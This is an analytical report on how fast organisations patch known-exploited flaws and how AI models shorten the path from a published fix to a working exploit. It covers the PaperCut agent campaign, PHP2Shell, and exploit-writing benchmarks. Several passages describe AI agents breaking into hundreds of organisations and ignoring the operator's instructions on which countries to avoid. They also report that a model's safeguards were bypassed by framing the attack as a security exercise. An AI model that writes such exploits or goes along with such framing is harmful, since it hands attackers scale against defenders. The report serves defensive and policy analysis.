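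Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* has the best-known figures on installation. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to the news site CyberScoop. These organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's KEV list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had more of these flaws to fix, 16, up from 11, according to Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026).

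Qualys, which sells patching tools, worked with Verizon on this analysis and published a longer version. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on 1.01 billion records, each of which follows one KEV-listed flaw on one machine. It presents them as survival curves, which medical researchers use to show the share of a group of patients still alive on each day. Here the curves show the share of flaws still open. They work better than an average repair time because they include the machines nobody ever repairs.

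The table gives the share still open at a number of days after CISA listed the flaw.

| Records from | Day 7 | Day 28 | Day 91 | Day 182 | Day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 – Oct 2022 | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 25.8% | 18.0% |
| Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 7.3% |
| Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 9.0% |

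About a third of machines were still open four weeks after an official warning that attackers were using the flaw. Elsewhere in the same publication, Qualys measures by calendar year and puts the share open at day 90 in 2025 at 11.9%, not 20.6%. It attributes such differences to the shifted window, but two months is a small shift for so large a difference. The day-90 figure is therefore uncertain.

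Qualys reports that owners closed 91% of the latest records, while Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed 26% of flaws. Both can be true, because Verizon's figure appears to require an organisation to fix every affected machine. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting the fix, an organisation with 14 affected machines would fix all of them about 27% of the time. Real machines aren't independent, but the example shows how a few unfixed machines, of which an intruder may need only one, can leave an organisation with a high score on Qualys's measure and a low one on Verizon's.

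The medians also measure different things. Verizon's median is 43 days and Moody's is 87, while Qualys reports 9 days from detection to repair. The Qualys figure is for single machines and counts only those that were eventually repaired. Measured from the CISA listing, the median for repaired machines in the latest cycle is 13 days. Including unrepaired machines raises it to roughly 18 days, assuming the share still open declines steadily between day 7 and day 28.

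Qualys also compared the average repair time for 52 prominent flaws with the date of the first known attack on each. For 88% of them, the attack came before the average organisation had finished the repair. Attackers had used 29 of the 52 by the day of disclosure, so no organisation could have prevented those first attacks by installing patches faster. Of the other 23, about 17 were attacked before the average organisation had fixed them. Attackers first used one of these, a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software, 71 days after disclosure, while the average organisation took 242 days to fix it.

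### Why the curve has a long tail

If every machine had the same chance of repair each day, the share of flaws still open would fall by the same proportion each day. In the latest cycle, that share roughly halved between day 7 and day 28. At that rate, fewer than 5% of the flaws would have been open at day 91, and almost none at day 182. The actual shares were 20.6% and 13.4%. The group must therefore include both machines that get fixes quickly and machines that get them very slowly or never.

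Laptops and other office computers are mostly in the fast group, because software can update them automatically. Qualys consistently puts their median under 14 days. The median for servers and network equipment is often months. It was 125 days for the WebLogic flaw and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE, the operating system of many routers and switches. An organisation may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period before it can restart such a system, and some systems run equipment that the organisation can rarely stop.

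Other machines stay open because their owners can't install a fix. The manufacturer may have stopped supporting the device and may never issue a patch, or the owner may not know the flaw is there. The logging library Log4j, for example, is built into many Java programs, often as a component of another component. When a severe flaw in it became public in 2021, organisations had to find all these copies, including any missing from their inventories, before they could replace them.

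The median repair time is almost useless as a guide to this group. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in another Java component, the median was 49 days and the mean was 266. The faster half of the machines therefore averaged at most 49 days, and the slower half at least 483. An organisation could cut the slower half's average delay by a year, or double it, without changing the median.

Qualys argues that owners now fix few of the flaws still open late in the first year, because the share still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between days 280 and 364 of the latest cycle. This slow decline is probably at least partly an artefact of the data. Qualys counts 47.3 million flaws as open at day 364, almost the same as the 47.1 million still open when its observations ended. In the previous cycle, the numbers were 15.1 million and 10.7 million, because owners went on making repairs after the first year. Most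 likely, Qualys hadn't followed many of the latest records for a full year but still counted the unrepaired ones as open at day 364. If so, the 9.0% will fall as more repairs come in. The 5.1% from the previous cycle is a safer estimate of the share still open after a year.

Automatic updating helps with the fast group, but it still takes weeks. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates reached half of them in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

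### What official deadlines achieve

In 2021 CISA issued a directive, BOD 22-01, that ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on its KEV list, generally within two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. In Qualys' data, the share still open at day 28 then fell from 44.6% to 27.0% over two years, and later rose to 35.0% while the directive was still in force. The fall is consistent with the list and its deadlines working, but Qualys' customers also include many private companies that the directive doesn't bind, and the first cycle coincided with the list's launch, when CISA added hundreds of flaws in one day. The list may have helped by showing which flaws matter, but these figures can't separate that from the effect of the deadlines.

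Patching in the first week has changed least. In all four cycles, between 58% and 64% of cases were still open seven days after the organisation's scanner first detected the flaw. Verizon's report, as quoted by the security company runZero, suggests that this may be a "speed of light" for patching. That comparison is too strong, because automatic updates can be faster and some organisations already patch faster. But testing and maintenance schedules evidently limit most organisations, and setting an official date doesn't make testing faster.

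Vendors meet deadlines for fixing flaws, such as Project Zero's, more often than agencies meet deadlines for installing patches. If a vendor misses its deadline, the details of the flaw are published, whereas an agency that installs a patch late faces no comparable automatic consequence.

CISA (2026) announced a new directive for US federal agencies on 10 June, BOD 26-04, which tells them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. It uses four criteria: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how serious the technical effects would be. These criteria produce a table with 16 tiers, according to the security company Tenable. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives the deadlines as 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next scheduled upgrade. CyberScoop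 reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA set the new deadlines partly because AI increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time available to fix them. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules. CISA only encourages other organisations to meet the deadlines.

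Three days is far faster than most organisations have ever managed. The directive could still work, because it reserves that deadline for a small group of flaws and is less demanding about the rest. But it can't help until a patch exists, which takes a median of about 9 days for attacked flaws. Until then, an agency can only disconnect the system or put some other barrier in front of it.

### The load in 2026

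The number of published flaws (CVEs) more than doubled in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Register that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November. The count came from VulnCheck, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU had a slightly lower count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Growth was fastest late in the year. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new records in January and 16,949 in October. Microsoft's July release fixed a record 622 flaws.

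AI is probably the main cause of the rise, but this can't be proved from the public records. A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. Lbath and colleagues found only 2,290 records from the first ten months that named an AI system as the finder, under 3% of the total, though most records don't name any tool. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs and more security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub.

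The work of patching has grown less than the number of reported flaws. One Microsoft update can carry hundreds of fixes, which an administrator installs together. Vendors' reports on their own software rose by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for third-party reports, so a larger share of reports now come from people who can fix the flaws. Exploited flaws have also increased more slowly than reported ones. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). An organisation that rushes to patch only flaws under attack therefore faces a modest increase in work. The work has more than doubled for an organisation that rushes to patch every flaw with a high severity score, because the share of scored flaws rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

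Some organisations are spending heavily to keep up with patches. Bank of America, for example, brought in 1,000 contractors to install them. A run of outages in November suggests that hurried fixes are also causing damage. Hendrix and Faler also list a report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the surge in patches has peaked.

So far the extra load hasn't clearly slowed the writing of fixes. The Zero Day Initiative's median reached 148 days in the latest quarter, the highest in the series, but that figure is based on 28 fixed flaws over six weeks. The effect on installation is harder to judge because Verizon's and Qualys' figures stop in 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so organisations were already falling behind before the number of flaws doubled.

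## Who attacks during the interval?

Different attackers use different parts of the exposure interval. Government spies and spyware vendors mostly use flaws before the public knows about them, while criminals mostly wait until a flaw is public and then attack as many organisations as they can. This matters for the timing of a model's release because some attackers can already buy the skill the model would give them and others can't.

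### Before the fix

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. The count comes from Google's threat intelligence group, which treats a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was available, even if it had already been disclosed. Google could link only 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). The table below combines confirmed and likely cases, and its first two totals come from Decipher's *Google: Commercial Surveillance Vendors Dominated Zero-Day Exploitation in 2025* (2026).

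| Attacker | Zero-days in 2025 | Favoured targets |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | phones and browsers |
| State espionage groups | 15 | network equipment and security appliances |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | business software |
| Unknown | 48 | unknown |

Commercial surveillance vendors sell spyware along with the exploits that install it, so their customers need money rather than skill. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. The lead was small, though. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports 15 firm attributions to vendors and 12 to states, seven of them to China. Some phone attacks that researchers uncovered in 2025 used three or more flaws each, so one extra attack of that kind could account for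 the difference.

The 48 unattributed zero-days could also reverse the ranking, and they probably aren't a random sample. Just over half of the zero-day attacks that Google attributed to state groups were on routers, firewalls and similar devices, which rarely run software that records intrusions. Charrier and colleagues believe their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of networks is too low for this reason. They give a similar warning about browsers, whose share of zero-days fell below 10%. Browsers have become harder to attack, but attackers have also become better at hiding.

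Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in business products, the most Google has recorded in such products. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products. The remaining 47 zero-days were in products for individual users, mainly computer and phone operating systems.

Spies have good reason to use zero-days sparingly, since every attack gives a defender a chance to notice the flaw and report it so the vendor can fix it. A spy who attacks three ministries can expect to keep the flaw secret for longer than a gang that attacks three thousand companies. Spies also try to stay hidden after they get in. Kutscher reports that in the 2025 cases Mandiant investigated, the median time between a break-in and its detection was 14 days overall but 122 days for espionage. Intruders using one family of spying software stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days,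 so by the time they find such an intruder they can no longer tell how it got in, and every count of zero-day attacks must therefore miss some.

Well-funded groups can hold several zero-days at once. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes one attacker that used zero-days in both companies' products. A China-linked group broke into technology companies in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues suspect it was stealing source code partly to look for more flaws.

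### After disclosure

Criminals make money from each victim, so they benefit from attacking many organisations quickly. They also divide the work, with one group breaking in and another stealing data or demanding a ransom. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, according to Kutscher, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. In 2025, 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases began with access obtained by an earlier intruder, double the share in 2024. A defender who leaves a minor break-in until next week may already have a ransomware gang on the network.

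Some criminals also use zero-days, and they tend to attack many organisations at once. Charrier and colleagues describe a campaign against customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations. The attackers were exploiting at least one zero-day by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and suspicious activity began as early as 10 July. In late September, someone claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion gang emailed executives at numerous organisations, saying that their data had been stolen. By stealing data from many organisations before the patch came out, the attackers could profit from the flaw without keeping it secret for long.

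State groups, meanwhile, are increasingly attacking after disclosure. Google has seen a growing number of China-linked groups attack flaws soon after they become public, which suggests that they write exploits faster than before and share them. The type of attacker is therefore only a rough guide to whether an attack comes before or after disclosure. In July 2025, a criminal group was using the same zero-day as a suspected Russian group that does both espionage and crime.

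### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Attackers exploit only one or two of every hundred disclosed flaws. Any explanation is partly guesswork because attackers don't publish their finances, but much of the reason is probably that a reliable exploit takes time to write, and attackers have to expect enough money from the victims to make it worthwhile.

Suppose a criminal expects a flaw to open 50 machines and to earn $2,000 from one in ten of them. The flaw is then worth $10,000. If a specialist needs three weeks to write the exploit and charges $15,000, the criminal would do better to choose another flaw. Even a profitable flaw may go unused if the criminal is busy with a better one. A gang that can handle ten new flaws a month will pick the ten most profitable. If the number of new flaws rose from 4,000 a month to 17,000, the gang would still exploit ten, and the share it exploits would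 fall from 0.25% to 0.06%.

VulnCheck's figures fit this account. In the first half of 2026, the company added only 10% more flaws to its catalog than in the previous six months, compared with the 45% rise in published CVEs. A third of the additions were in content management systems, which run many websites, so one exploit can work on a huge number of them. Attackers were also relatively quick to exploit flaws in security tools and in software for managing an organisation's devices. VulnCheck thinks this is because these products are widely installed and give access to many other systems.

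Other explanations may also matter. Many flaws are hard or impossible to exploit in practice, and some attacks go unrecorded. Attackers can also break in without exploiting a flaw. Exploits started only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and tricking someone over the phone started another 11%.

If limited capacity is a large part of the reason, the exploited share isn't a fixed property of software. In the example above, an AI agent that could write the exploit for $500 would turn a loss of $5,000 into a profit of $9,500. Attackers would then exploit flaws they now ignore, including those in products with few users. They would still need time to make use of each break-in, so cheap exploits might leave them with more victims than they could handle. Something like this seems to have happened in the PaperCut campaign.

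### PaperCut: one operator and 395 organisations

PaperCut is a program that schools, offices and libraries use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker published a warning about security flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of decoy systems, traced what one attacker then did with AI agents. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian.

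| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its warning |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator starts work and downloads the software with and without the fix |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Agents begin the main campaign, with 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
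| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 systems compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

By the end, the agents had broken into at least 440 systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of those systems, 204 were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than to deliberate targeting of schools.

The operator began four days after the warning but needed less than four hours to get from an empty workspace to a first victim, so most of the delay came before any work on the exploit. An organisation that installed the fix within three days, the deadline CISA now sets for the most dangerous flaws, was safe from this campaign. But if the operator had started on the day of the warning, organisations that took the full three days could have been compromised that same evening. In Qualys's data, well over half of known-exploited flaws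 were still open a week after an organisation first detected them, so the operator would have had plenty of targets on either start date.

The attacker in this case was already experienced. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since early July because of attacks on other companies' products. The agents gave the attacker the speed and reach of a team. Someone with no experience might have gained less from them, because the attacker still chose the target, built a test network and prepared tools for use after each break-in.

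The later stages of the campaign were much less successful. The agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. (The 12 may be slightly low, because GreyNoise's table of victims by country shows none in Australia, where its timeline has the operator gaining full control on the first day.) Full control was rare partly because the operator left many victims alone after the first break-in. Where the agents did gain full control, the work took between 5 and 144 minutes, so the operator could probably have gone much further with more time. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the operator planned to rob the victims or sell the access to another group. Selling it would get around the operator's lack of time, and criminals already have a fast way to hand victims over.

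The agents were also hard to control. The operator had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's table lists 20 compromised systems in eight of those countries. This makes such agents risky for a careful spy, because a break-in at the wrong place can expose an operation, but a criminal who wants hundreds of victims can tolerate a few mistakes.

Ordinary defences still helped. A web firewall stopped the agents at one organisation without anyone needing to know about the campaign. Some of the organisations that lost control of their whole network had never fixed the flaws from 2021 that the agents used to take it over.

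Safeguards at the leading American developers made little difference to this attack. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but the operator had connected it to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company best known for open-weight models. In its summary, GreyNoise identifies the model only as DeepSeek's. If the operator had downloaded a copy, no company could have monitored it or shut it off. Giving defenders a better model first would have helped only if it had led PaperCut's customers to install the fix sooner, or had found the flaws early enough for them to install it before 31 August.

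### PHP2Shell: two months of secrecy and a leak

In the second case, defenders had the AI model first. In 2026, researchers found that two old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, could let a stranger take over a server. They called the pair PHP2Shell.

An outside audit of PHP had found one of the flaws in 2024. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) quotes the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, on why it had not fixed the flaw: every possible fix threatened to break something, the security team made decisions by consensus, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run commands on a server. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from the Foundation's own description of the delay.

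OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a 2026 programme that gave open-source projects access to the company's models for security work. Researchers at the security company Calif used one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find a critical flaw. The cloud security company Wiz independently found this flaw and a second one. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that Calif then used AI to build working exploits for bugs considered unusable in 2024.

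| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An audit finds one of the flaws, but work on a fix stalls |
| August 2026 | Calif's findings alarm PHP's maintainers, and a private effort to prepare fixes begins |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October, 02:00 UTC | The first of several demonstration exploits appears, and more attempts follow |
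| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes |
| 25 October | Researchers find evidence of a campaign that took over 25 servers |

The PHP flaws stayed secret for about two months while OpenAI, the maintainers and their partners wrote fixes and prepared protections. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says they wanted the patches ready at disclosure because the newest models can produce exploits so quickly. The Hacker News reports that the secret leaked a day before the fixes came out and that disclosure had been planned for 22 October.

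Several people seem to have contributed to the leak. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports the Foundation's complaint about Chainguard, which distributes secured versions of open-source software and had shipped the fixes to its customers early. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes someone else who spread the news without knowing it was meant to be secret.

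Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified shipping the fix early, because withholding a fix for a flaw attackers already have protects only the attackers. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that the reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision. Amazon's findings partly support Lorenc, since somebody apparently had exploit information by 17 October. But a single attempt on a decoy is weak evidence for risking showing every attacker how to attack most of the web, and an early fix for one company's customers doesn't protect anyone else.

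The leak was also a predictable result of warning people in advance. PHP reaches websites through many distributors and hosting companies. Each one that gets advance warning can protect its customers sooner, but also adds people who might leak the secret. If n people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, that is 18% for 200 people and 63% for 1,000. These numbers are only examples, but they help explain why a secret can hold for weeks among a few researchers and then leak once distributors learn of it. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan in which a project's maintainers decide who learns first. The maintainers know the software best, but someone still has to warn the distributors.

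Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker got the information, according to its account quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Someone in the group preparing the fixes may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, as Wiz had done. Amazon then saw more attempts in the twelve hours before the fixes came out, and these differed enough to suggest several attackers. It couldn't say whether any of them would have worked on a real system. PHP2Shell's time to exploit is −4 days if failed attempts on decoys are counted, but nobody has shown that an attacker took over a real server before the fixes came out.

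Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October while their owners waited for the fixes or installed them. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that large-scale attempts began soon after the release, but few seem to have succeeded. Another decoy server did record a successful attack, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation as of late October. The 25 servers were compromised in what the security company Dream, also quoted by Tsai, believes was a Chinese campaign that used AI. At least one was in an environment connected to the US government. The attacker combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit to get full control.

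The two months of preparation must have contributed to this mild outcome, since fixes and other protections were ready within a day of the leak, but the flaws were also hard to exploit. Wiz said in late October that it knew of no public exploit that worked against whatever server an attacker chose, although some of its partners had private ones that worked against a variety of targets. Tsai links to one possible explanation, that attacks which work on a quiet test machine tend to fail on a busy website. If the exploit had been as reliable as the one for PaperCut, the day between the leak and the fixes could have been disastrous, because agents like those would have had most of the web to attack.

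Easily available skill helped defenders first in this case, because Calif and Wiz reported what they found. The model's main contribution was to show that a shelved flaw was dangerous, which made repairing it urgent. Attackers can do the same with other old bug reports that maintainers have judged harmless, many of which are public. After the flaw became public, the only attackers known to have benefited were a small number who could make a difficult exploit work. In the PaperCut case, where the exploit was reliable, one person could attack hundreds of organisations in two days.

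Some PHP servers will stay vulnerable for a long time. The fixes of 21 October covered the four most recent release lines of PHP, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. To get a fix, their owners have to move to a newer version of PHP, which may mean rewriting parts of their websites. An attacker who gets a reliable exploit next year can still use it on servers that haven't been upgraded.

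## How much does AI shorten the path from a fix to an attack?

A fix for a software flaw also shows where the flaw was. In the invented file-transfer server, the fix adds a check on the length of file names. Anyone who compares the old and fixed versions will see the new check and can guess that the old one mishandled long names. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. It is easiest with open-source software, where the change often appears in the public code days or weeks before users get a version that contains it. With closed software such as Windows, an attacker has to wait for the update and then compare compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

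After finding the flaw, an attacker has to trigger it on demand, usually by making the program crash, then turn the crash into control over the program, and often get past other defences. For comparison, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis, in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit, and the WannaCry worm, which struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017. These timings are poor measures of how long the technical work takes, because they include any time attackers spent doing something else. WannaCry also used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, so its creators didn't need to study the patch.

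### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several of the company's models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs websites' code. Each model received the public code change without the accompanying test, which might have shown how to trigger the flaw, and had no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview crashed the unfixed engine for 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It turned eight of the crashes into working exploits in roughly 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to ship these fixes in Firefox after publishing them.

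An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach. It also had to fail on the fixed version, which is a good check that it used the intended flaw. But the test covered only the engine. In the full browser, a sandbox separates website code from the rest of the computer, and an attacker usually needs another flaw to get out of it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also explains that a flaw in the sandbox is useful only to an attacker who has already taken control inside it.

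The Windows test used 21 flaws that were too recent for the models to have learned about in training. The models received the old and new compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the old one's code, a list of differences and Microsoft's public notice. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, for a total of about $2,200. The first crash took 31 minutes, but a crash is not a working exploit. The model built full exploits for eight of the flaws for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours.

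The models differed most at the last step. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed Windows with 15 of the flaws, almost as many as Mythos Preview, but turned none of them into a full exploit. The eight exploits give full control of a computer only to someone who can already run programs on it.

Some of Anthropic's conclusions go further than these results. Xiao and colleagues write that one person can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, but Mythos Preview needed up to 18 hours and failed on 13 of the 21 flaws. They also say Mythos Preview would have finished before any Windows device received the patch, citing Microsoft's automatic service, which takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. That schedule leaves many devices exposed, but some will have updated on the first day.

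Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

### Six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations when Anthropic ran its tests. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 too could build complete exploits on its own.

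Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an experiment testing what GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox users. They and others at the research group Epoch AI designed it to resemble an attack by someone with little skill or money. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before shipping them, and disguises them as ordinary improvements. For each release, the model got that version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public on the release date. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers told the model to look for fixes not yet in the stable release, then gave it no more help. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes, choose flaws and combine them into an attack.

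The goal was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Such an attack could steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12 hours.

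Six out of six counts releases, so it doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. The six results also aren't independent, because Firefox releases a week apart share most of their code and every attack on the most recent ones needed an additional, unpublished flaw. Cornelißen reports that the model rediscovered this flaw in every attempt. Against those releases, the experiment therefore tested the model's ability both to exploit a published fix and to find a new flaw. If the model hadn't found the new flaw, the attack couldn't have got past Firefox's other defences.

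The $1,000 figure is the computing cost of a successful attack on one release, after setup. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which is about $17,000 for each of the six releases. A real attacker starting from nothing would probably pay between $1,000 and $17,000 per release, since much of the team's spending was on research that nobody needs to repeat. The cost per release would also fall with each new one the attacker targeted.

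Mozilla fixed the additional flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks much harder, but when they published, they did not yet know whether such attacks would work against 159.0.

Mozilla already ships Firefox updates about once a week, but that wasn't fast enough here. The six releases were current for just under seven days on average, so an attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had almost five days before the next release, plus the time users took to install it. More frequent releases help, because each one can force the attacker to start again.

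A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that a published fix doesn't automatically lead to a cheap attack.

No provider's safeguards interrupted the experiment, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, as any attacker could. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch AI's experience was similar.

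### What the benchmarks measure

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the larger of two public tests of exploit writing. It contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). The model gets a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix, so the benchmark measures the second half of the path, from a known flaw to a working exploit. The models had two hours per flaw, with the developers' misuse filters turned off.

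| Model | Flaws exploited, standard defences off | Exploited again, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

At best, a model exploited about 17% of the flaws with standard defences off and 5% with them on. The models' real ability was probably higher. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, and some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The table also leaves out cases where a model took control through a flaw other than the assigned one, which happened 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action.

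ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to the situation after a patch because it uses flaws that already have fixes. According to Epoch AI, it tests models on 41 such flaws in V8, keeps the standard defences on and gives partial credit for each step towards full control. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16 and reached full control with 21 of the flaws, while GPT-5.5 scored 5.51 and did so with two. A person gave both models occasional hints, but Mythos Preview still scored 9.55 without them. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's makers checked the results.

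These scores date from the spring of 2026, and later models do better. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* lists a score of 78% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 62% for Mythos Preview if the 78% is a share of the same 16 points. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports November results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). The best model in ExploitGym had exploited 22 of 193 kernel flaws (11%) with defences off. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws differ and OpenAI may have allowed far more time, but only a very large difference in conditions could explain the whole increase.

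### From a working exploit to a break-in

In each of these tests, a model attacked a machine that the researchers had prepared. A real attacker also has to find organisations that run the vulnerable version, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. Someone using the Firefox attack would need to get people to visit the malicious page while they were still running a release the attack worked on. Security software might then notice the theft, or the stolen file might be worthless. In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents broke into 395 organisations but took full control of only 12 networks.

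Defences also affect whether an exploit works. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 used one V8 flaw to gain full control, but failed on the same flaw when Wang and colleagues turned on the standard defences. A company with several layers of protection may therefore survive an exploit that works in a test. But it can't assume, as it might have a few years ago, that nobody will write an exploit in the first week.

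Some real attackers now work at similar speeds. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Dream, whose team watched an attacker build an exploit nine hours after a flaw's disclosure and aim it at government customers.

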